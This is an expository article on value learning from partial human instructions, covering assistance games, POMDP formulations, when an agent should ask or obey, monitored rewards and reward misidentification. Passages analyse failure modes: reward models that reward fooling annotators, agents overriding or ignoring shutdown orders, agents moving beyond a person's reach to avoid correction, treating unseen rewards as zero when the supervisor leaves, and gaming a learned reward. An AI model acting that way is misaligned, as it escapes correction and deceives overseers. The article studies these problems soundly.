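# Value learning from incomplete human instructions in partially observable environments

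## What does it mean for an agent to learn its objective from a person?

In value learning, an artificial agent infers its objective from what a person says, does or approves of, instead of receiving it from its designers. An agent here is any program that chooses actions to achieve some end, such as one that controls a household robot, edits files or carries out tasks as a chatbot. Much of the early theory dealt with cases where a competent person demonstrates the task and both the person and the agent see everything that matters. The usual case is harder because people give instructions only in some situations, the agent sees only part of its surroundings, and the person sees only part of what the agent sees and does.

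Designers may want an agent to learn its objective from a person because objectives are hard to write down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. The best policy under that rule is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, repeatedly. The rule sounds reasonable but is incomplete. The dissertation *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete statement of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person. An agent that remains unsure of the objective and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it at least has a way to find out what the designers left out.

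Suppose a person asks a software assistant to clean up a shared project folder full of old drafts. The assistant could delete the superseded drafts or move them to an archive, where they would still take up space and turn up in searches. The better choice depends on what she wants, which "clean up" does not specify.

### From rewards to behaviour, and back again

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting step by step in which the next situation depends only on the present one and on the action. The *state* s is everything about the present situation that bears on what can happen next: which files exist, where they lie, which documents link to them. An *action* a is something the agent can do, such as deleting a file. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *reward function*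 R(s, a) scores single steps, and the *return* is the sum of those scores over a whole course of events,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away adds 8.1 to the return. A *policy* π(a | s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

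Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) does the reverse, starting from optimal behaviour and looking for the reward function behind it. A designer who can do this no longer has to specify the reward by hand, which Arora and Doshi (2018) list as the first attraction of the method in their survey of the field. But Ng and Russell found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the person does. To choose among the candidates, they preferred the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This heuristic is a sensible tie-breaker, but it is the designer's assumption and is not derived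 from the behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two further faults in the simple plan of watching people, learning their reward function and acting on it. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning and adopts that person's reward function would seek coffee for itself. Defining the robot's objective as reward *for the person* easily fixes this. The second fault is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A helpful person would explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are, and a helpful robot would ask what the steam button does, but the formalism of 2000 did not account for such teaching or questions.

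### A goal the assistant cannot see

Meanwhile, a different line of work had started from the helper's side. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied programs that help a user reach an unstated goal. (They call the user "the agent" and the program "the assistant", whereas here the agent is the program.) In one of their test cases, the user clicks through folders on a desktop computer to open or save a file, and the program predicts the destination and offers shortcuts.

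Fern and colleagues' model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, is an MDP with a goal g added. The user draws g from a finite set at the start and keeps it to the end. The user and the program take turns acting. The program sees the state of the world and all the user's actions, but never g. Fern and colleagues describe the user's behaviour with a fixed policy, which gives a probability for each action given the state and the goal, and which "need not be optimal in any sense". They suggest picturing the result as a stack of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, all sharing the same states. The program starts in one of these MDPs without knowing which.

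This is a special case of a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the general model of acting over time when the true state is hidden. A POMDP adds to an MDP a set Ω of possible observations and a function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. Since the agent does not know the state, it keeps a *belief* b, a probability distribution over the possible states. After each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

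b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each possible current state, and the factor O reweights each state by how likely it makes the agent's latest observation. (The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.) In the hidden-goal case, the only uncertain part of the state is g, which stays fixed throughout an episode, and the agent learns about it from the user's actions. For example, a user who opens "Projects" and then "2024" is probably not looking for holiday photographs.

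Acting well on such a belief can be much harder than maintaining it. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a deterministic effect, so no efficient general solution is known. They call the cases used in the proof pathological because the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late. Using approximate methods, their assistants substantially reduced users' effort in two game-like environments and in folder navigation.

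### The assistance game

Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, a mechanism that produces actions. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat her as a second player, who can take into account that the agent is learning from her. This gives her a reason to teach, even if the immediate result is worse.

Later authors call the whole family *assistance games*. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces their origin to both of these papers, which used different names for them. In an assistance game, two players receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward parameter, θ, which determines the reward function. θ can be a single weight or a whole specification. For a coding task, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, θ could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

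A CIRL game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ from a distribution that both players know. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose actions, receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), and see each other's actions. (The superscript H marks the human and A the assistant; many papers write R, for robot, in place of A.) Then the world moves to its next state. The agent's policy may depend on the history of states and actions but not on the rewards. This restriction matters because an agent that could observe its rewards would soon work out θ without the person's help.

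The version in which sight is limited needs two more ingredients. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, define a partially observable assistance game as the tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ}, O, P₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the folder case |
|---|---|---|
| S | possible states of the world | which files exist, where they are, what links to them |
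| Aᴴ, Aᴬ | actions open to the person and to the agent | giving an instruction, opening a file; deleting, archiving, asking |
| T | probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | deleting a draft removes it and breaks every link to it |
| Θ | possible values of the reward parameter, of which only the person sees the true one | "wants a short folder" or "wants a full record" |
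| R | the shared reward, given state, both actions and θ | how good this step is for her |
| Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ | what the person and the agent can each observe | her file listing and messages; the contents of files the program opens |
| O | probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions | whether a deletion shows up on her screen |
| P₀ | probability of each starting state and θ together | what is likely before anyone has acted |
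| γ | the discount factor | how much next month counts against today |

CIRL is the same list without Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ and O, since there both players see the state itself.

A solution is an *optimal policy pair*, that is, a policy πᴴ for the person and a policy πᴬ for the agent that together maximize the expected return

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴬ; θ) ]

with the average running over everything that chance decides, θ included. This is the best the two could do if they agreed on their strategies before the person learned θ. No real user and program hold that meeting. So one often fixes a model of the person's policy instead and looks for the agent's *best response* to it, the policy that earns the most alongside a person who behaves in that way. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that this smaller problem is an ordinary single-agent POMDP, and the hidden-goal model is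 an early instance of it.

Every entry in the tuple is an assumption, and the strongest is that a fixed θ exists and the person knows it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) note that preference learning can fail when people are still finding out what they want, and they study a robot that helps such a person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the preference to change from round to round, as long as the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins.

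*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if some human values are incommensurable, so that no common scale ranks them, then the "true utility function" the agent is trying to estimate does not exist. The assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. The formalism can't answer this objection, because every element of Θ has to score outcomes and the theorems about assistance games depend on that condition. The condition seems harmless when an agent is working with a folder of drafts, but much less so when it is advising on whether to move a parent into a care home.

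### Three things that can be hidden

The tuple keeps apart three gaps in knowledge that are easy to run together, and the folder has room for all of them.

The agent does not know the objective, θ, which the person observes. It may have read every file and still not know whether she cares more about a short folder or a full record, because the answer is not in the files. The agent can infer it only from her behaviour or from prior knowledge of what people like her tend to want.

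The agent also does not see the whole world. Suppose a client telephoned the person yesterday and asked to see the March draft again, and the assistant has no access to the call. If she now says "leave the March one alone", the instruction makes sense given the call, but to the assistant it looks like an unexplained preference for the March draft. An agent that attributes everything it cannot explain to her preferences will learn the wrong θ from a sensible instruction. Ωᴬ and O represent this limit on what the agent observes.

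The person also does not see the whole world or all of the agent's work. The assistant has opened every document on the shared drive and found that another team's report links to eleven of the old drafts. She sees only a file listing and a final message that the clean-up is complete. If she replies "looks good", she is judging the listing and the message without knowing about the eleven broken links. Ωᴴ and O represent this gap.

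Emmons and colleagues define part of this precisely, using the notion of private information. The agent has private information if it observes something that can't be worked out from what the person observes. The program that found the eleven links has private information, and so does the person, who knows about the telephone call. They also show that the person can form well-calibrated beliefs about the state of the world from her limited view, even when the agent's actions make her observations less informative. This requires her to know the agent's policy and the rules of the game, but few users know the policy of the software they use.

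The hidden-goal model and CIRL contain only the first of the three gaps, and much of their mathematical convenience comes from that. Because θ is the only private information in CIRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the search for an optimal policy pair to a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and reward parameter. Some optimal pair therefore depends only on the current state and the agent's belief about θ. This simplification no longer applies once each side can also have private observations of the world. Finding an optimal policy pair is then NEXP-hard in general, as Emmons and colleagues note, and general exact methods take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Shah and colleagues already allowed partial observation in their 2020 definition but, according to Emmons and colleagues, did not study its consequences.

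### Reading a choice as evidence

To learn about θ from a person's action, the agent needs a model of her behaviour that specifies how likely she would have been to take that action under each possible θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that how much a single action changes the agent's belief therefore depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else.

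The most common model is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which a person chooses better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state it in a general form. If the person picks an option c from a set C, and r(c) is the reward that c brings under θ, then

P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C. The number β says how rational the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows without limit she always picks a best option. Jeon and colleagues also offer a reason for this particular shape: it is the least committal distribution (in technical terms, the one with maximum entropy) for somebody whose choices are, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β.

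Suppose the assistant in the folder case offers either to delete the superseded drafts (x) or to archive them (y). At the start, it considers two objectives equally likely. Under θ₁, the person wants a short folder, and x gives 2 more units of reward than y. Under θ₂, she wants a full record, and x gives 1 unit less than y. She has β = 1, and she picks x.

With two options, only the difference in reward matters, and the formula gives:

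P(x | θ₁) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

P(x | θ₂) = 1 / (1 + e¹) ≈ 0.27

Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the prior probability of the objective and divides by the total:

P(θ₁ | x) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77

The agent's belief that she wants a short folder has risen from 0.50 to about 0.77. It stays below 1 because someone who wants a full record would still pick "delete" about one time in four. A second, independent choice of the same kind would raise the belief to about 0.91. If she had picked y the first time, the belief would have fallen to 0.14, and archiving would have been better because the expected advantage of deleting would have been 0.14 × 2 − 0.86 × 1, or about −0.6.

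These figures depend heavily on β. If the agent had assumed β = 5, the single choice of x would have raised its belief to 0.99, and with β = 0 the belief would have stayed at 0.50. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from theory and experiment, that setting β too high is particularly harmful. An agent that overestimates the person's reliability will treat her mistakes as preferences. The calculation also assumes that she understood both options as the agent did. If she did not know about the eleven links, she was responding to a different reward difference from the one the agent computed.

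It is easiest to see how an agent should act on an uncertain belief once it has finished learning. In a small game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the person prefers paperclips to staples. They assume she makes two staples whenever θ is below one third. A robot that starts with no idea of θ and sees her make two staples spreads its belief evenly between 0 and one third, and it does best to act as if θ were the average, one sixth. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, so it makes 90 staples.

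Jeon and colleagues argue that different kinds of human behaviour fit the same formula, as long as the designer specifies the set of options the person was choosing from, C, and what each option means for the agent's behaviour. When the person compares two sequences of actions, C has two members. When she demonstrates a task, C contains every sequence she could have performed, so a demonstration carries more information. In their example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it, a demonstration shows both that the person cares about reaching the goal and that she dislikes wear on the rug, while a comparison between two routes that both reach the goal can show only the dislike of wear. An instruction in words has no reward of its own, so the designer has to map it to the behaviours that would satisfy it. "Delete the old ones" might stand for several different sets of deletions, and if the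 designer gets the mapping or C wrong, the inference will be wrong too.

Comparisons are the best-known of these sources because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots. People rank pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the rankings with a version of the formula above, then train the chatbot to score well on that model. This usually yields a single best-fitting reward function rather than a distribution over several. Laidlaw and colleagues object that such training gives a chatbot little incentive to stay uncertain about what the user wants or to ask, and that it rewards any answer the annotator approves of, including one that fools the annotator. In an assistance game, the agent's payoff is the person's actual reward, so fooling the person does not in itself increase that payoff. This advantage holds for the game as defined,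 but building the agent still requires a model of how people behave, and Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant trained with a poor model could do badly with real people.

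## How does the agent learn when the person can instruct it only in some states?

During a task, an agent that is unsure of θ has to decide whether to act on its current belief, wait for more evidence, or go and ask the person. Once the designer has fixed a model of how the person behaves, all three options are available in the single-agent POMDP that Shah and colleagues described, and the agent can compare them by expected reward.

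### Asking, waiting and acting as one problem

The designer starts with the person's policy πᴴ(i | s, θ), the probability that she gives instruction i in state s if her reward parameter is θ. Silence is one of the possible values of i. The hidden state of the POMDP is the pair (s, θ). When the agent can see s, each instruction or silence revises only its belief about θ:

b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(i | s, θ) · b(θ)

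The value of being in state s with belief b is then

V(s, b) = maxₐ { Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) + γ · E[V(s′, b′)] }

where the expectation runs over the next state and over whatever the person does or does not say there. The first term is what action a earns now, on average over the objectives the agent still considers possible. The second is what the agent can expect to earn later, when it may know more. A question usually earns nothing now and may annoy the person, but it can raise the second term. No separate rule for when to ask is necessary. Research on decision-support software had already taken this approach in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, which starts from the observation that users' preferences can differ widely even when everything else about the decision stays the same.

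The reduction depends on the person's policy staying fixed. If she adapts her instructions to the agent, the two policies have to be found together. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) note in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update* that the earlier POMDP method for doing this has an action space that grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ, because each action specifies what the person would do under every θ. With four possible instructions and ten values of θ, there are 4¹⁰ (more than a million) such rules. Malik and colleagues removed an exponential factor by using the fact that the person in CIRL has full information.

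Holding her policy fixed avoids that problem, but the problem that remains can still be very large. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test environment, θ has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values, so no program could store a probability for each one.

### Where the person can speak

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simple model of a person giving orders, the *supervision POMDP*. At each step the person recommends an action. The agent sees the state and the recommendation, then chooses an action. The person's orders affect the world only through the agent's actions.

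In this model the person can recommend any action in any state. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) restricts the shutdown order to certain "button states". The designer can restrict any instruction in the same way, by giving each state s a set I(s) of the instructions available there. In some states that set contains only silence.

When the agent interprets a person's instruction, it should take into account which instructions are missing from I(s). Suppose the folder view in the clean-up program has buttons for "delete" and "archive", while "leave everything alone" is on a settings page. If she presses "archive", that is evidence that she prefers archiving to deleting, but not that she prefers archiving to leaving the drafts where they are, since the folder view doesn't offer that option.

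Duplicate options cause a different error. If the view has three buttons that delete the drafts and one that archives them, the Boltzmann formula predicts that a person who is indifferent between deleting and archiving will delete them three times in four. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* avoids this in a block-building task by treating actions with equivalent effects as the same action.

Silence follows the same rule as speech. Suppose the agent thinks that an action has a 0.5 probability of being unwelcome. A person who sees an unwelcome action objects 80% of the time, and she never objects to a welcome one. The agent acts, she sees it, and she says nothing. Then

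P(unwelcome | silence) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6

If she could not see the action, or had no way to object, she would have been silent in either case, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

Often the agent does not know whether the person is watching. If there is an even chance that she is, one silence lowers the probability that she disapproves only to 0.375. If she is either watching throughout or away throughout, and the agent repeats the action many times, the probability never falls below one third, because silence cannot rule out that she is away. An agent that wrongly assumes she is watching would put the probability below 1% after three silences, despite having learned nothing about her wishes.

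The agent may have other evidence of what a person wants where she has given no instructions. Shah argues in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that the state of the world is a source of information about people's preferences. For example, a carefully labelled archive going back ten years suggests that somebody values old drafts, even if she has never said so. To use this evidence, the agent also needs a model of how the archive came to look as it does.

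### When an instruction is worth a detour

If the person can give instructions only in some states, the agent may have to go to one of them. Suppose either deleting or archiving is right, but not both. The right action gives a reward of 10, the wrong one gives -20, and doing nothing gives 0. The agent can first open a chat with the person, which reduces its reward by 1, and her instruction there is correct 95% of the time.

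With even odds, acting at once would earn 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average, so without an instruction the agent does best to do nothing. With one, it earns

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 − 1 = 7.5

The detour is therefore worth 7.5, against 0 for doing nothing.

Now suppose the agent is already 98% sure that deleting is right. Deleting at once earns 9.4 on average. If the agent asked and she said "archive", its confidence in deleting would drop to about 72%, and deleting would still earn more than either alternative. No instruction could change what the agent does, so asking has no benefit and the detour just reduces its reward by 1.

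With these numbers, the detour is worthwhile until the agent is about 92% sure. From there to about 97%, a contrary instruction would still make the agent hold back, but she would give one too rarely to justify the detour. Above 97%, the agent would overrule her. These figures assume that the agent's confidence is justified. An agent that is 98% sure for bad reasons will skip the question just as readily, which is the weakness of letting the agent calculate whether to ask.

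The person may also be absent. If she answers the chat only one time in ten, the detour at even odds yields 0.1 × 8.5 − 1 = −0.15 on average, so the agent should leave the folder alone.

Whether the agent should ask also depends on how often it will use the answer. At 95% certainty, her instruction raises the expected return of a single decision by about 0.48, which is less than the agent loses by taking the detour. If the agent faces the same decision three times and one instruction settles all three, the gain is about 1.4, which exceeds that loss.

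Questions can also change how the person responds later. In *When To Seek Help (2024)*, the hidden part of the state is the person's trust in the robot, which can be low or high. The robot observes how complex the task is, how the last attempt went and what the person does. When it chooses whether to seek assistance, it considers how the choice will affect her trust. The POMDP can include such effects if the designer has a model of them. Here, that model comes from data on human behaviour.

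### Paying to see the reward

In a related line of research, the person or some other process scores the agent's actions. In *active reinforcement learning*, the agent sees the reward for an action only if it accepts a penalty. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the long-term value of that information. The paper reports that computing this value exactly is intractable even in multi-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options and nothing else changes, so it proposes and compares heuristics.

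Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, relate the problem to a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the agent's belief about the unknown rewards is part of the state. Their agent knows how its actions change its state but not what reward each state gives. It should query everywhere when every later reward affects an early choice between paths, as in their Early Fork environment. Querying a reward that could not change any choice would incur a penalty without any benefit.

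*Beyond Optimism (2024)* describes a *monitored Markov decision process*, in which whether the agent sees its reward depends on a second process, the monitor, with its own states and actions. At each step the environment generates a reward rᴱ, and the agent receives either that number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable". The agent also receives a separate reward for interacting with the monitor, which can represent a penalty for asking. A fixed penalty per observation is a simple case. An action may affect whether rewards are visible for a long time afterwards. For example, the agent might have to walk to a button and press it before it sees any rewards.

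In a monitored process, a hidden reward may be large, whereas in a sparse-reward problem the agent sees every reward but nearly all are zero, so they give it little guidance. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (2025)* gives the example of a human supervisor who scores the agent and then leaves. The agent no longer sees a score, but the task has not changed, and the supervisor would still give the same scores if present. A program that records ⊥, the mark for an unseen reward, as zero would learn that damage carries no penalty while the supervisor is away.

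Some rewards may never be visible, whatever the agent does. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs) (2025)* calls a process "hopeless" if, for example, no reward is ever observable. No exploration strategy helps in such a process. Similarly, an agent in an assistance game would have to act on its prior if the person could never speak and nothing else carried information about θ.

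### Acting before any instruction has come

An agent may have to act before it receives any instructions. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study this as a *delayed specification game*. The agent sees the state of the world and starts with a probability distribution over reward functions. At a random time, the person tells it the true reward function in full. The timing does not depend on that function or on anything the agent does, so the agent learns nothing about what she wants from her silence before then.

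After the announcement, the agent follows an optimal policy for the announced reward function. The open question is how it should behave beforehand. Turner and colleagues proved that the expected return splits into two parts. One is the reward the agent collects before the announcement, averaged over the possible reward functions. The other, which they call POWER, depends on how well placed the agent is when the announcement comes, averaged over the same functions. Their example is a restaurant with no customers yet, which does best to prepare for a range of likely orders.

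If the person has the same probability p of speaking at every step, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, which is far easier to solve than a POMDP. Its reward function is

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)]

and its discount factor is (1 − p)γ. Here V*(s) is the best return available from s once the agent knows the true reward function, and both averages run over the possible reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence (2022)* records surprise that this discount factor is strictly lower than the original γ. It is lower because each step may be the last before the instruction arrives.

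To illustrate the trade-off with the folder, suppose that archived drafts yield a reward of 0 per day under either objective. Deleted drafts yield 2 per day if the person wants a short folder and −1 per day if she wants a full record. The two objectives are equally likely, and γ is 0.9. The agent can delete archived drafts later but can't restore deleted ones.

On average, deleting earns 0.5 per day, so an agent that expected no instruction would delete, for a total of 5. Now let it archive the drafts and wait. If she speaks at once, waiting is worth 9: half the time she wants a short folder, and the agent deletes a day late for a return of 18, and half the time it leaves the archive alone. With a probability p of hearing from her each day, archiving and waiting is worth

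9p / (0.1 + 0.9p)

At p = 0.2, an average wait of five days, that comes to about 6.4, and the agent should archive. At p = 0.05, an average wait of twenty days, it comes to about 3.1, and the agent should delete. The break-even point is p = 1/9. The agent avoids deleting only because it might receive an instruction, so if it correctly concludes that none will come, it will delete, which is irreversible.

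Turner and colleagues use the delayed specification game to explain methods that penalize an agent for side effects. One of these, attainable utility preservation, subtracts a penalty whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The game's solution has a similar form. It maximizes the average reward minus p/(1 − p) times the loss of future ability compared with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The weight on that loss is 0.25 at p = 0.2 and 1 at p = 0.5, so the agent should count a loss of options more heavily when an early instruction is more likely.

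They tested the idea in two small gridworlds. In one, an agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner on its way to a goal, and in the other, it could bump into a pacing person. They compared an agent that used the penalty with one that pursued only the given reward, told each the true objective at step 10 of 20, and scored both on objectives that neither had seen. They present the results as evidence that the formalization is reasonable, and environments this small can hardly support a stronger claim.

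The assumption about timing is the one that fits least well when the person can speak only in some states. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent which keeps its own options open may move out of the person's reach or prevent her from correcting it. Their game excludes both by making the time of the announcement independent of the agent's actions. If p varies with the state instead, the agent has a reason to stay where she can reach it. In the folder example, suppose an open chat window raises p from 0.05 to 0.2. The value of the agent's best plan rises from 5 to about 6.4, so the agent should accept a loss of up to about 1.4 to keep the window open.

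### Should the agent follow the instruction?

Once the person gives an order, the agent in a supervision POMDP still chooses whether to follow it. Milli and colleagues analyse this choice in a simplified version where each state is independent of the last, so the agent gains nothing by exploring or by moving to a better place to ask. The reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a), where φ lists measurable properties of action a in state s and θ gives the weight of each.

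The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward the agent expects to earn over always obeying orders. The first theorem is that an agent which picks the best action for its average estimate of θ, given all orders so far, never has a negative advantage in expectation. This is because obeying is one of the agent's options and it has already taken the order into account as evidence, so departing from the order can only be an improvement on average. A further theorem is that this optimal agent always obeys if and only if the person never gives a suboptimal order. When she does make mistakes, the agent can sometimes tell from her earlier orders that the latest one is wrong.

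The guarantee holds only if the agent's prior, its reward model and its model of the person are correct. Carey shows that this condition matters a great deal for shutdown orders. The guarantee is also relative to an agent that has an order to obey at every step. In states where the person cannot give an order, the rule "always obey" does not determine an action, so the agent has to rely on its own estimate or on some default.

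Milli and colleagues simulated the game with 10 actions and 10 features, drawing the weights and features at random. They set β to 2. In their notation a higher β means a more erratic person, so this corresponds to 0.5 in the convention of Jeon and colleagues. The simulated agent used the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, the value that makes the orders so far most probable. It obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best. When the person was more erratic, the agent could gain more in the end, but it took longer to do so because her orders were weaker evidence.

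Unlike the optimal agent, the maximum-likelihood agent follows the first order it receives if some θ would make that order the best one. Its actions also do not change if the designer gets β wrong, because a wrong β rescales the estimated weights but does not change which action scores highest. The optimal agent balances the orders against a prior, so a wrong β makes it give the orders too much or too little weight, which can change its actions.

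Errors about which features matter do more harm. When the simulated agent had irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more than it should have but still reached the full advantage. When it lacked features the person cared about, it obeyed too little, and its advantage could be negative. For example, a person might tell an assistant to delete half the drafts because other documents link to the rest. If the assistant considers only clutter, deleting everything is best when clutter is bad and deleting nothing is best when clutter is good. No weight on clutter makes "delete half" the best action, so the assistant treats a sensible order as a mistake.

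Milli and colleagues use this symptom as a test, which they call policy mixing. The agent obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether it would have followed each one had it been the first. If the share of orders it would have followed is clearly below 1, the agent is probably missing features, and it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement. With ten orders in the initial period, this agent did better than an agent without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

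Carey describes an error that the test cannot catch. Suppose the person always chooses a good action over a bad one, and a programming mistake makes the agent record both as the same action. The agent's predictions of her orders look perfect, but when the initial period ends, it carries out the bad action every time. If the person can speak only in some states, the test also covers only orders from those states, so a feature that never varies there can be missing without the test revealing it.

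### When preferences carry over to other states

The agent can use what it learns from instructions in states where the person cannot instruct it only if something connects those states to the ones where the person can. In the model of Milli and colleagues, the same weights θ apply in every state, which provides this connection. Turner and colleagues allow every possible assignment of rewards to states. If the prior then treats the states as independent, learning one state's reward reveals nothing about any other's. The same difficulty arises in monitored processes when an agent keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* observes that needing to see the reward for every pair limits where a learned reward model is useful.

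Shared weights alone are not enough, because an instruction is evidence only about features on which the available options differ. Suppose the person has instructed the assistant many times, but only in private folders that nothing links to. The assistant may learn precisely how she weighs clutter against keeping a record. But no option in those folders breaks a link, so the weight she puts on broken links does not affect how likely she is to choose each option. However many more instructions she gives there, the assistant's belief about that weight stays at the prior, unless the prior makes that weight depend on the others.

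Now the assistant moves to a shared drive. It has learned that deleting is worth 2 units more than archiving when no links break. Each broken link harms the person by an unknown amount, which the assistant takes to be anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability. If deletion would break two links, the total harm cannot exceed 2, so deleting is at least as good as archiving, and the assistant can decide using only what it learned in the private folders. With four links, deleting and archiving are equally good on average, and a reliable answer about how much she minds broken links would be worth 0.5. With eleven links, archiving is so likely to be better that the answer would be worth only about 0.18.

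These figures assume that the assistant's model includes broken links as something she might care about. Without that feature, the assistant will treat the shared drive as another private folder and delete the drafts without asking.

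## What if the agent cannot see what the person's judgement depends on?

Even if the designer knows that the person cares about broken links, the assistant may be unable to see them. Suppose it sees only each draft's name, size and date, while the person remembers which drafts other teams have linked to and judges the clean-up by whether it breaks those links. Her choices then depend on links that are missing from the assistant's data, so a reward model fitted to that data can only relate her choices to the drafts' names, sizes and dates.

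### How visible features stand in for hidden ones

Suppose that deleting a draft is worth 2 − n to her, where n is the number of links the deletion breaks. In the folders where she compares samples of the assistant's work, drafts happen to have one link for every two years of age. A draft of age a years therefore has a/2 links, and the rule 2 − a/2 predicts her choices exactly as well as the true rule does. The assistant learns that she dislikes deleting old drafts, although she doesn't care about their age.

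Suppose the true reward is wₓx + wᵤu, where the agent sees x but not u. If u = cx throughout the training data, the best-fitting weight on x is wₓ + cwᵤ, which combines the effects of both features.

The learned rule fails where the relation between x and u changes. On another drive, a ten-year-old draft may have no links and one from last week may have five. The assistant scores deleting the old draft at −3, when its true value is 2, and deleting the new one at about 2, when its true value is −3. More comparisons from the original folders would not help, because the two rules agree there. The assistant's own actions can also change the relation. If saving an old draft again resets its date, doing so raises the learned score for deleting it without changing its links. An agent that searches for high scores may well find such an action.

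### A robot that learned to feed without seeing the food

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gives an early demonstration. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot arm has to bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. No people took part, so the simulator's built-in reward function stood in for the person's preferences. That function depends partly on where the food ends up.

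Tien and colleagues first trained an expert policy on this true reward. They then produced runs of varying quality by making the expert act at random for anything from none to all of its steps, and they used the true reward to label the better run in each pair. A neural network learned a reward function from the labels, and a new policy trained for a million steps to maximize that learned reward. They compared three conditions:

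| Reward used to train the policy | Food visible? | Successful runs | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | Yes | 97% | 126 |
| Learned from comparisons | No | 4% | −121 |
| True reward | No | 99% | 129 |

In the second condition, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The learned reward put extra weight on part of the distance between spoon and mouth, which does matter. It also put weight on one joint angle and two components of the robot's movement that, according to Tien and colleagues, do not affect the true reward.

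In the third condition, a policy with the same restricted view, trained on the true reward, succeeded almost every time. This shows that it is possible to feed a patient without seeing the food, so the fault lay in the learned reward. But the true reward still depended on the food. Every spill during training lowered the policy's reward, and the policy could learn to keep the spoon steady from that signal alone. The experiment therefore shows that a good policy exists for the restricted view, but not that an agent could find one without a reward that reflects the food.

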